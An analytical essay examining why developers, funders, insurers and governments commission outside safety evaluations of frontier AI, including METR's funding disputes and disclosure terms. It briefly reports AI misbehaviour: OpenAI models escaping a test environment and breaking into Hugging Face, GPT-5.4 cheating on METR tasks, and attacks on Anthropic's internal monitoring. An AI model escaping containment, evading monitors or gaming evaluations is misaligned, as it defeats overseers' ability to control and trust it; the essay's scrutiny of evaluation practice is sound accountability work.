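The scores also measure how much a report explains, so a bad test can score well if it is fully documented. They do not rank developers by their overall concern for safety either. In a sample of providers, Google averaged 1.30 and Meta 1.18, while DeepSeek scored 0.77, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51. Anthropic has gone further than most in letting outsiders examine catastrophic risks, yet its reports explained less about these seven topics than DeepSeek's did.

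The trend over time is more useful for judging motive. Reports on five new models averaged 2.0 for environmental costs in the second quarter of 2022, while reports on eleven models averaged 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. The average for bias fell from 1.4 to 0.32 between the second quarters of 2022 and 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the following quarter. Each quarter has so few models that a different mix of developers can change the average considerably. But Reuel and colleagues also compared successive models from the same company. Meta reported in detail on bias for OPT and its first two Llama models, but only vaguely for its most recent release.

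Developers had reported on environmental impact before, so a lack of methods doesn't explain why they now report less. Outsiders can't easily supply the missing figures, because they would need the developer's own data on computing power and data centre locations. The scores don't show whether companies stopped measuring or only stopped publishing. Either way, a developer motivated only by risk management would have no particular reason to report less, whereas one that publishes for an audience would do so once the audience lost interest or the figures became awkward. Developers the researchers interviewed gave similar explanations. Developers never widely reported on some other topics, and only 15 of their 186 reports mentioned the working conditions of labellers and moderators.

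### Philanthropies and the evaluators they support

Foundations can't change a model themselves, so the reasons they give for their grants mostly involve someone else using the results. Open Philanthropy argued in 2025 that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role others expected of them. It wanted harder tests of AI agents (systems that pursue complex goals with little supervision). It cited the use of its earlier benchmarks in pre-release testing as a sign of progress.

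Founders Pledge, which directs charitable donations, gave Apart Research $200,000 for a six-month project on whether AI models manipulate people, and also funded related work at the research organisation FAR.AI. Both evaluations were for the European Union's AI Office, which was about to gain new enforcement powers, and Founders Pledge wanted to make the AI Act's standards enforceable by then. Donors paid for the tests, non-profits ran them, and the regulator would decide what to do with the results. The grant fits a risk management motive well, because Founders Pledge identified in advance who would need the results and by when.

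*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluation organisations consistently avoid mentioning extinction, which makes them ideal for funders and employees who privately worry about it. That would give donors another motive, legitimation, because funding evaluation would let them act on this fear while appearing respectable. The claim about what evaluators say is too sweeping, since METR writes openly that humanity could lose control of AI systems and that the harm could be enormous. Donors may still prefer evaluation because it sounds moderate, but this is hard to tell from outside because a donor who simply thought evaluations were useful would make the same grants.

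The form of the funding matters as well as its source. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines organisations that assess AI systems in Africa, including Sunbird and Lelapa, and concludes that grants for single projects can produce high-quality evaluations but can't sustain an institution. When a grant ends with the report, nobody is left to test the next version of the model or to build up knowledge of how people use it. None of the African cases combined a permanent team, a mandate of several years and its own computing power. Kenya's AI safety institute had the team and the mandate, but no public record shows that it had dedicated computing. If an AI agent's reliability changes with each update, as the theory of testing assumes, a funder that cares about the risk should prefer to pay for a permanent team.

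Some evaluators reduce their dependence on donors by selling part of their work. Epoch AI studies trends in AI and runs benchmarks. According to its *Support us*, it charges partners at least as much as an industry consultant would and spends any profit on its mission, mainly its public research. It promises to disclose sponsorship and data agreements with industry. It also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, which gives it income that no single donor controls but also a financial interest in the industry it studies.

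### Customers and insurers

Business customers want to know whether an AI system will work for them. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, is one of a wide range of companies that evaluate AI systems for clients, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained that many existing evaluations measure only performance. They leave out, for example, how often a model writes code with security holes or how much its answers vary when someone rewords a question. Curi says part of the problem is that some tests grew out of developers' efforts to market new models.

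Companies can make money by meeting this demand. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds industry-specific benchmarks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. But a customer's interest in safety is limited to what could go wrong in its own business. A bank might pay to learn whether a model writes insecure software, but it has much less reason to pay for a test of whether the model could help a stranger grow a virus, even though a pandemic would hurt the bank too.

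Insurers would have reason to pay for safety evaluations, since they lose money when they misjudge a risk. Suppose an insurer offers AI companies cover for losses up to $50 million. Half the companies are careful, with a 1% chance of a full claim, and half are careless, with a 5% chance. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it has to charge each company $1.5 million to break even. The careful companies, whose expected loss is $0.5 million, may decide to go without. If they do, the insurer is left with the careless ones and has to charge $2.5 million. An evaluation that distinguished the two groups would let it sell to both.

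An insurer whose policy pays at most $50 million would not test for everything, because it would gain nothing from learning whether an accident might cost $100 million or $1 billion. It might also exclude the worst dangers from the policy and never test for them. Public examples of insurers commissioning safety evaluations of frontier models are hard to find, and for now the argument that they will rests mainly on what they have done in other industries.

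Consultancies can work for both AI developers and their customers, which creates conflicts of interest. Accenture supplies Anthropic with embedded evaluators through Faculty, its specialist AI business, and Anthropic pays for the work directly. Accenture also has a separate arrangement with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's products in large companies. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict. Anthropic did acknowledge that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and said the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long run.

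### METR's funding and the dispute over its independence

METR has tried harder than most evaluators to avoid developers' money, and its funding is better documented. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative based at the conference organisation TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports a total of about $38 million for a joint project with the research institute RAND, including about $17 million for METR. Other named supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute. METR also gets a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

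METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) said that each of the organisation's main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. By August 2026 METR had far more, with its *Updates* page reporting commitments of around $71 million over six months. CNBC compared this with the $13.6 million in total contributions that METR's tax filing showed for 2024.

The increase is large, but these figures measure different things. A commitment is a promise that a donor may pay out over several years, while the tax filing records contributions for a single year. The Audacious Project's share for METR alone exceeded the total 2024 figure, presumably because not all of the money counted towards that year. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* doubles the $71 million to get an annual figure of $142 million, which assumes that donors will keep making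 commitments at the same rate.

METR has a policy of refusing company money, and it accepted no payment from OpenAI when two METR employees and a contractor investigated how OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Companies do give METR free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. In one report, which NPR quotes, METR acknowledged that the free tokens and its work with unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". The report also disclosed that METR shares a research centre, Constellation, with some AI company staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with company staff.

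These ties became a political issue in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named METR as a possible embedded evaluator. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, publicly questioned METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic. Sacks had already accused one of Anthropic's founders of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025). That history may explain why he raised the subject, but METR's own disclosures confirm that personal ties exist.

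Curi described some of the ties between evaluators and developers. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, and an Anthropic employee had just left to work at METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation had ended. This reply addresses money and the most direct form of the conflict, but not friendships or careers that move between evaluators and developers. METR says it handles those through a conflict-of-interest policy and by disclosing any conflicts that remain.

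Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, applied the legal standard for accountants to METR. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and Gyges thinks METR would probably fail such a test. In NPR's report, Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, offers the usual defence that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. Former colleagues are hard to avoid in a small field, but an evaluator with money to hire could still keep close friends and partners of a company's staff off the team that examines the company.

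Kevin Bass, a Substack author, alleged that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz owns a stake in Anthropic that enriches the philanthropies he supports, and that those philanthropies fund METR, which then writes favourable reviews of Anthropic. Protos reported the claim but did not verify it. Forbes reported that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had moved an Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, and Moskovitz has said that he does not benefit personally from the shares. Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, replied that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation.

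The rest of the chain is hard to check. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, lists hundreds of public stocks by name in its tax filing but groups private investments under general headings, so a reader can't tell whether Anthropic is among them. METR names many donors without giving the amount for each. A funding map built from such documents can show who gave a grant, but often not where the donor's wealth came from. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they examine, but that wouldn't settle a complaint about what an evaluator's donors own.

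Even if every link in the chain held, Bass would still have to show that the money affected METR's findings. There is some evidence that METR is not lenient with Anthropic. In March 2026, METR reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking the company's internal monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities. One critical report can't rule out leniency elsewhere. A fair test would compare METR's reviews with those of an evaluator that had the same access but no such ties.

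METR's founder, Beth Barnes, has conceded part of the critics' case. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, she wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". She also wrote that METR needs so much money because it has to compete for staff with the companies it evaluates. METR still has fewer than 50 full-time employees.

More donations would help METR pay salaries, and it could presumably use some of the $71 million to pay for computing that it now gets free, but no donor can buy it access to an unreleased model. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

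## What developers say about their reasons

Developers choose most of their outside evaluators, so they should know best why they commission evaluations, but they also gain the most from a flattering answer. Their executives and safety staff give reasons publicly when they write posts, sign pledges and answer questionnaires. Employees and hired auditors also give confidential interviews to academics, who don't name them. People have different reasons to distort the truth in each setting, so a motive they mention in both is easier to believe.

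### Purposes in public documents

Besides supplementation, the Frontier Model Forum lists confirmation and robustness as functions of outside assessment. For confirmation, outsiders check the developer's work by rerunning its tests, reviewing the tests' design or assessing whether the results support the conclusions. For robustness, they apply their own methods or attack the model's safeguards.

Much of the forum's advice fits a risk management motive. The forum suggests rerunning tests whose results were surprising or close to a danger threshold, which are the cases where a second test is most likely to change a decision. It recommends reviewing a test's design early, while the developer can still improve it, and warns against treating a failure to find a danger as evidence that there is none.

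But the forum gives its members wide discretion over outside assessment. The opening paragraph of its document limits such assessment to "appropriate contexts" and then adds "where appropriate". Even open-ended assessment, which is meant to bring in a fresh method, can be done by employees who are independent enough of the main testing team. The document describes practices that members use or have considered, so outsiders can't tell from it what any one company does. It also excludes assessments of legal compliance, so we can infer little from its silence about legal pressure.

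In its 2025 post on outside testing, OpenAI wrote that outside assessments help inform its release decisions. It gave the example of gpt-oss, where reviewers' criticism led it to change its worst-case experiments. OpenAI published the recommendations it had adopted and its reasons for rejecting the others. This is better evidence of risk management than a statement of purpose, because OpenAI acted on the criticism and published details that readers can check. However, the post contains no example of an outside finding that delayed or stopped a release.

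By May 2026, OpenAI was also telling evaluators how to test. In its playbook, OpenAI described the purpose of outside evaluation as providing extra evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards, and it hoped its advice would inform national and international standards. It asked evaluators measuring a dangerous capability to use the strongest realistic tools and budget, and to call the result a lower bound if the model's score was still rising when the budget ran out.

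Stronger tests make a model look more dangerous, so a developer that wanted an easy pass would be unlikely to ask for them. But they also make the model look more capable, and a high score on a hacking test can impress customers as well as alarm them. OpenAI asked evaluators to run at least one baseline in Codex, its own coding product. Some of its advice, however, lowers scores. When METR tested GPT-5.4, the model appeared able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but human reviewers found that it had cheated on some of them. The estimate fell to about six hours when those successes were excluded. OpenAI cited this as an example of good practice, although the higher estimate would have been more useful for marketing.

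The playbook also lists what evaluators should disclose: the claim they tested, the tasks, the exact system, the budget, the methods for drawing out the model's abilities and the checks on validity. The list omits who requested the evaluation, who paid, how many days the evaluator had and who could block publication. If standards bodies copied this list, readers would learn very little about the terms of the commission.

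OpenAI published priorities for outside assessors in September 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company wanted assessors to challenge its assumptions and reach their own conclusions. They would examine its safety cases for training, internal use and public release. A safety case is a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of a particular activity. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* lists three other areas: critical safeguards, dangerous capabilities and serious incidents in which a model acted against its developer's intentions.

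This scope is much closer to what we would expect from a developer trying to manage risk, because assessors who arrive during training can influence decisions that a test just before launch can't. But the offer also followed a run of embarrassing incidents, when a developer that wanted public approval would make one. Developers would get time to fix a flaw before the assessor published it, and could request redactions. These conditions also have two explanations. Security researchers commonly accept such a delay so that attackers can't exploit an unrepaired flaw, but it also allows a company to announce the flaw and the repair together.

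### The White House accord

The executives who signed the accord on 29 September 2026 talked mostly about confidence. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg of Meta as saying the companies wanted to give Americans and their customers "confidence that the technology works in the way that we intend". According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, the accord's measures had the same aim. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said, "Safety is how trust is earned" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

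Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers. Companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor or evaluator check it too, and have a board committee receive the reports and make sure the problems get fixed. The outsider therefore assesses the company's controls, and the terms don't require it to judge whether a particular model is safe enough to release.

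The signatories did give the auditor a way to reach people with the power to act, which a company interested only in appearances would not need. But they left most of the details open. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that they agreed on no common auditor or single testing method, so each company can choose a strict examiner or a lenient one. They planned to meet regularly to develop standards.

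The accord also mentions that its measures might become law. A company that expected such a law could have signed to prepare for it or to show that it was unnecessary. The people in the room disagreed about this. Basu reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's adviser, treated it as proof that the companies were already taking responsibility. Trump called it "morally binding".

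Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that other executives, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, came to the meeting but did not sign. The promise was vague and unenforceable, so if companies had signed only to win approval, every company there would have had some reason to sign. The others may have had doubts about the promise, or the White House may have wanted a short list.

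### What the safety frameworks promise

Developers attach conditions to outside testing in their safety frameworks, which are more deliberate than remarks at a White House meeting. Charnock and colleagues found that Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise such testing "as appropriate", while OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible".

"As appropriate" lets the developer decide whether a model needs outside testing, who should do it and how long it should take. The developer need not explain a decision to skip it. The developer also influences both conditions in "when available and feasible", though having two conditions makes that phrase seem firmer. Fewer evaluators are available at a week's notice than at three months' notice. If an evaluator needs 20 working days and the developer has scheduled the launch in ten, that schedule is the only reason the test isn't feasible.

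But the shortage of evaluators is real. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that METR had declined to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly because it lacked the capacity and was prioritizing a longer pilot with OpenAI. A developer that had promised a METR evaluation before every release would have broken its promise through no fault of its own. A better clause would require either an outside test before each major release or a public explanation of why there was none. Developers would keep their flexibility, and the public would know when a test had been skipped. None of the quoted phrases includes this requirement, and a developer that cared only about managing risk would lose little by adding it.

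*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can kill people. The criteria covered identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost no company stated in numbers how much risk it would accept, specified the capabilities at which it would pause development, or searched systematically for unknown risks.

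They also calculated that a company could reach 52% by adopting, for each criterion, the best practice that any of the 12 already had. Closing the gap between 35% and 52% would need no new science, because the wording was already public in rivals' frameworks, so ignorance is a poor explanation for the gap. Cost or a reluctance to make promises that outsiders can check might explain it better.

These scores measure documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework. From 2028, Illinois's auditors will check whether large developers have met their obligations on safety frameworks, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the framework's promises vague. A low score may therefore come from a company that tests thoroughly but doesn't want to be held to it.

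The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reached a similar judgement. It uses the same four headings for frameworks, but a panel of seven experts gives the grades. In July 2026 Anthropic got a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−, while DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute observed that the leading American companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached, which suggests that compliance was a motive.

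Over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Some made pausing depend on what competitors did. A company can have an honest reason for this, since pausing alone may only let a less careful rival take the lead. But an evaluation is less useful when the developer has committed to doing less about a bad result. Frameworks became more detailed about testing while the promised consequences became weaker, which is easier to explain as an effort to gain legitimacy than as risk management.

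### Terms that companies disclosed

The index also includes a survey in which companies describe the conditions they set for outside evaluators. Five of the nine companies answered it in 2026. The table covers the most capable models publicly available that spring and combines the survey answers with what the institute found in the companies' system cards.

| Developer and model | Outside testers | Deepest access | Payment | Publication | Timing |
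|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | US and UK government institutes, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular | Model without safety training or filters, for two to three weeks | Offered to all; some decline | OpenAI must approve anything about tests before release | After wide use inside the company |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK government institute | Early version, with its full written reasoning | Not stated | Evaluator may publish after company review and possible redaction | Not stated |
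| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Model with safety filters off, for two to three weeks | Paid, whatever the result | Google DeepMind writes the summary and has the final say | Not stated |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Apollo Research, Irregular, Scale AI and others | Model without safety training or filters | Not stated | Not stated | Before wide use inside the company |
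| Z.ai, GLM 5 | None commissioned | – | – | – | – |

xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral did not answer, and the institute found no details of outside testing before release for their models.

The timing column is the most relevant to motive. OpenAI's outside testers finished only after many of its teams were already using GPT-5.5. This order makes sense if the main danger is customer misuse. But the risk that a model will escape its developer's control begins when employees first use it, so the results came too late to guard against it. Outside testing at OpenAI was therefore a check on public release. The September priorities, which cover training and internal use, were an implicit admission that this was too narrow.

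OpenAI and Meta gave some testers access to a model that would answer any request, which makes dangerous abilities much easier to find. Google DeepMind told the institute that it keeps no record of testers' questions or the model's answers. Without that record, a developer can't study the questions and train a model to pass. OpenAI offers the same protection on request, but only where technically possible.

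Companies disclosed less about their financial ties to evaluators. OpenAI listed only METR and the two government institutes as having no financial ties to it. This implies that Apollo, Irregular and SecureBio do have such ties, although OpenAI said that none of them has a role in its governance. Anthropic left the question about its evaluators' independence blank.

Every company that described its publication terms kept some power over the results. Under OpenAI's terms, which were the most detailed, an evaluator who tests a model after its release may publish freely, but results from before release need approval. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 show that some confidentiality duties lapse after two years, except for trade secrets. Two years is a long time in AI, so the public would probably have little use for the results by then. OpenAI added that government institutes also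 sometimes prefer to keep their full findings private.

The institute also looked for independent reviews of each developer's own dangerous-capability tests, which the Frontier Model Forum calls confirmation. It found no mention of one for any of the nine companies' current models. OpenAI had shown that such a review was feasible by arranging one for gpt-oss in 2025, but the index examined GPT-5.5 instead. Confirmation is the first function on the industry's list and the one that would most directly expose a developer's mistakes.

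The terms of voluntary evaluations can change easily from year to year because companies don't need anyone's permission to change them. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, Z.ai reported that a Chinese state-affiliated academy had tested its model without limits on use and could publish without approval. In 2026 it reported no outside testing before release. xAI said in 2025 that it had given an unnamed evaluator more than five weeks of access, then skipped the next survey. Google DeepMind's longest reported access period fell from three to five weeks in 2025 to two to three weeks in 2026, though it began naming its evaluators. These answers concern different models, and nobody outside the companies checked them.

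Terms can also improve. OpenAI admitted its first four embedded evaluators in November 2026, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a newsletter post by thezvi, describes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the missing material affects its conclusions. It can't publish what employees told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

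Apollo has also announced in advance that it will publish two reports. If only one appears, everybody will know to ask about the other.

OpenAI justified the arrangement by writing that public reports by independent assessors could show people more clearly how companies manage risk, and that the assessments supported its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sam Altman as saying that outside opinions would become "increasingly important and valuable". thezvi noticed that OpenAI cited the accord but not Altman's earlier, stronger promise of employee-level access, and suspected that the company was retreating from that promise.

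### What employees and auditors say in confidence

Interviews with people inside the companies are rarer. In 2025 Reuel and colleagues, who also scored developers' reports on social impact, interviewed ten people who work for developers. One interviewee said that evaluations get run if they support adoption, affect business metrics or "if regulation forces us". The first two reasons are commercial, and adoption depends partly on whether customers regard the developer as responsible. The third is compliance. Preventing harm to the public is not among the reasons, except where the harm would affect the business.

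People tend to give answers that make them look good, which researchers call social desirability bias. They seldom volunteer an unflattering reason unless they believe it, so such a reason deserves some weight. But an employee can look good by criticising the company. Someone whose team has too little money for bias testing may blame managers for caring only about sales, while the managers might describe the same budget as a sensible choice between risks.

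These interviews concerned harms such as bias, pollution and poor working conditions, which rarely threaten a developer's survival. A model that helped someone start an epidemic could kill many people and destroy the company. An executive might therefore neglect carbon figures for commercial reasons but, out of fear, commission a test of whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus. The remark explains the decline in environmental reporting fairly well, but it doesn't explain testing for biological weapons risks nearly as well.

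Ten interviews like these can show that a motive exists and how it works, but they are also too few to show how common it is. If a tenth of the people who commission evaluations held a view, a random sample of ten would include none of them 35% of the time. If exactly half the sample gave regulation as a reason, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

Earlier researchers mostly talked to auditors. Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024), in *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, interviewed 34 people in seven countries who worked on ethics audits of companies' AI systems. They identified regulation and reputation as the main drivers of these audits. Many companies were preparing for laws that did not yet apply to them, as the theory of compliance predicts. The audits focused more on topics that regulators had emphasised (bias, privacy and whether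 people could understand a system's decisions) than on other ethical principles.

These audits usually produced little or no public reporting, which is odd if reputation was one of the reasons for them, since an unpublished report can't win a company public approval. One explanation is that the companies were trying to avoid a scandal. A company that privately checks its algorithms for bias because it fears bad press will want to find and fix the bias, much as a company worried about the harm itself would. So when someone gives reputation as a reason, they may mean either a wish to look responsible or a fear of exposure, and only the first is clearly a legitimation motive.

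Auditors have only a partial view of their clients' motives. They hear the reasons a client gives when hiring them, and a manager asking for a budget may find that a legal deadline is more persuasive than a moral concern. Auditors also meet only the companies that buy audits, so their accounts would omit a developer that found a danger with its own staff and quietly fixed it. Most of these audits concerned ordinary commercial software, for which discrimination and privacy laws already existed, whereas developers of frontier models were testing for biological and hacking risks before any law required it. Regulation may therefore have been a stronger motive for the auditors' clients than for frontier developers at the time.

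An older study shows that auditors had little trust in companies to commission audits voluntarily. For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini catalogued 438 individuals and 189 organisations involved in auditing algorithms, surveyed 152 people and interviewed ten industry leaders. Their first recommendation was a law requiring companies to undergo independent audits against clear standards. They also wanted companies to be required to disclose the main findings. Auditors would profit from such a law, so their support for it should be treated with some caution, but the recommendation fits the later evidence that companies seldom published audits voluntarily.

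Auditors have their own motives. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2025), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, interviewed 35 audit practitioners and compared their needs with the software tools available. They found many tools for setting standards and testing systems, but fewer for discovering harms or for advocacy after an audit. At least some of the practitioners, then, saw measurement as a step towards holding a company to account. A client who wants a private check and an auditor who wants public consequences can agree on every test but disagree about the contract's terms for publishing the results.

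### Where the accounts agree

Zuckerberg and Huang both gave trust as a reason at the White House, and the interviewed employee made the same point more bluntly by talking about adoption. Winning customers' trust is probably a real motive, and executives have little reason to hide it, since it sounds respectable.

Both groups also mention a shortage of people. The Frontier Model Forum expects developers to hire outsiders when they lack expertise or are short-staffed, and the auditors whom Schiff and colleagues interviewed complained of too few staff and too little money. Meta's list of testers, for example, includes four firms that helped with biological threats, from modelling them to designing tests and interpreting the results, and a developer may need such help whatever its motive.

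What interviewees said differs most from what developers say in public on the subject of law. Interviewees openly named regulation as a reason. In public, developers prefer to present themselves as ahead of the law. The accord's signatories, for example, acknowledged that their measures might later become legal requirements but committed to them anyway. They may be sincere, but a company that expects a rule has good reason to present itself this way before the rule takes effect.

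OpenAI's public documents also repeatedly mention blind spots, missed risks and flawed tests, while the quoted interview remark mentions none of these. But the confidential studies cover social impact and ethics audits, and the public documents mainly cover catastrophic risks, so the contrast is less damning than it would be if both described the same evaluations. Interviews with release committee members would be a fairer comparison, particularly if researchers asked what the committee did the last time an outside evaluator reported a problem.

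## Governments as commissioners

Governments don't sell frontier models, so they have less reason than developers to make the models look safe, but they have other interests. A government may commission an evaluation to protect the country from attack, inform its policies, shape technical standards, help domestic companies or reassure the public. Its budgets, agreements and published results show which of these aims it cares about more reliably than its ministers' speeches do.

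### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its mission, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, is to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe frontier AI systems are. It can't approve or ban a model, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* points out, but it passes its findings to developers so they can strengthen their safeguards. Brundage and colleagues report that AISI has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

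AISI designs and runs its own tests. It picks models likely to match or beat the best existing ones and concentrates on the dangers that could do the most harm. It starts with quick automated tests. If the results are worrying or surprising, testers spend another week or two trying harder to draw out the model's abilities. If those results are alarming too, experts attack the model for several weeks, and AISI may run trials comparing people with and without the model's help.

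A commissioner trying to manage risk on a limited budget would test in much this way, running automated tests first and reserving the expensive ones for models that have already raised some concern. The weakness is that if the automated tests miss a dangerous ability, the model never gets the thorough tests. AISI acknowledged that it didn't know how far the quick tests could substitute for the slow ones.

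The institute also wrote that the science was "too nascent" for evaluations to certify a system as safe. A test that finds no danger can't rule one out, because a determined user may get more out of the model with better prompts, extra training or new tools. AISI said its tests were a long way from matching such a user. A government that mainly wanted to reassure people would have had little reason to publish this. Still, AISI named public confidence as one benefit of independent evaluation, and ministers have gone further. When Britain became coordinator of the international network of institutes in December 2025, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called trust in AI "a necessity". The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, described public trust as vital to AI adoption.

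On 14 February 2025 the institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, and the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. AISI's priorities before the change already included hacking, chemical and biological misuse, and AI agents that escape human oversight, alongside psychological harm and the manipulation of people's beliefs. The renaming was therefore more a change of emphasis than of direction.

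AISI published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. It found that AI systems' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks had risen from under 9% in 2023 to around 50%, and that testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tried. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's accompanying press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, said the report was not meant to recommend policies. It also mentioned growth, new jobs and "huge strides" in safeguards. The findings look like policy knowledge, since they describe the whole industry and include bad news, but the press release reads more like reassurance.

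All of this testing depends on voluntary agreements, and Britain has no major AI developer of its own. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, but Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting the institute test it first. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a letter from AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, who said no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1.

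Britain regained early access within weeks. Narayan announced on 12 October that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added, in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

ANI's *Build machines that serve us* reports that the talks ran from a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King in Scotland to the United Nations in New York. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, the institute is central to Britain's attempt to keep a foothold in AI and to play a different political role from Brussels. Influence is therefore probably one reason Britain spends the £66 million. Promoting a national champion is a poor explanation, because Britain doesn't have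 one.

### From the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented this as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security". Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* described the work as largely unchanged, with CAISI still testing frontier models for hacking, biological and chemical dangers.

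CAISI's access to models grew in May 2026, when it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its earlier deals with OpenAI and Anthropic had already been renegotiated to match Trump's AI Action Plan. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives three purposes: prompting voluntary product improvements, informing the government about AI capabilities, and tracking international competition.

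Microsoft signed a similar agreement with AISI. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reports that Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, gave two reasons for testing: to stay ahead of risks such as AI-driven cyberattacks and to build trust in AI systems.

The US government also buys AI systems. NIST reports that CAISI agreed with the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, to support evaluations during procurement. This fits a risk management motive well, since a bad result could change what the government buys.

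Publication became more restricted in 2026. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The order lets the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* stresses that the order gives nobody the power to license a model or block its release. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes the order's provisions for access before release as voluntary.

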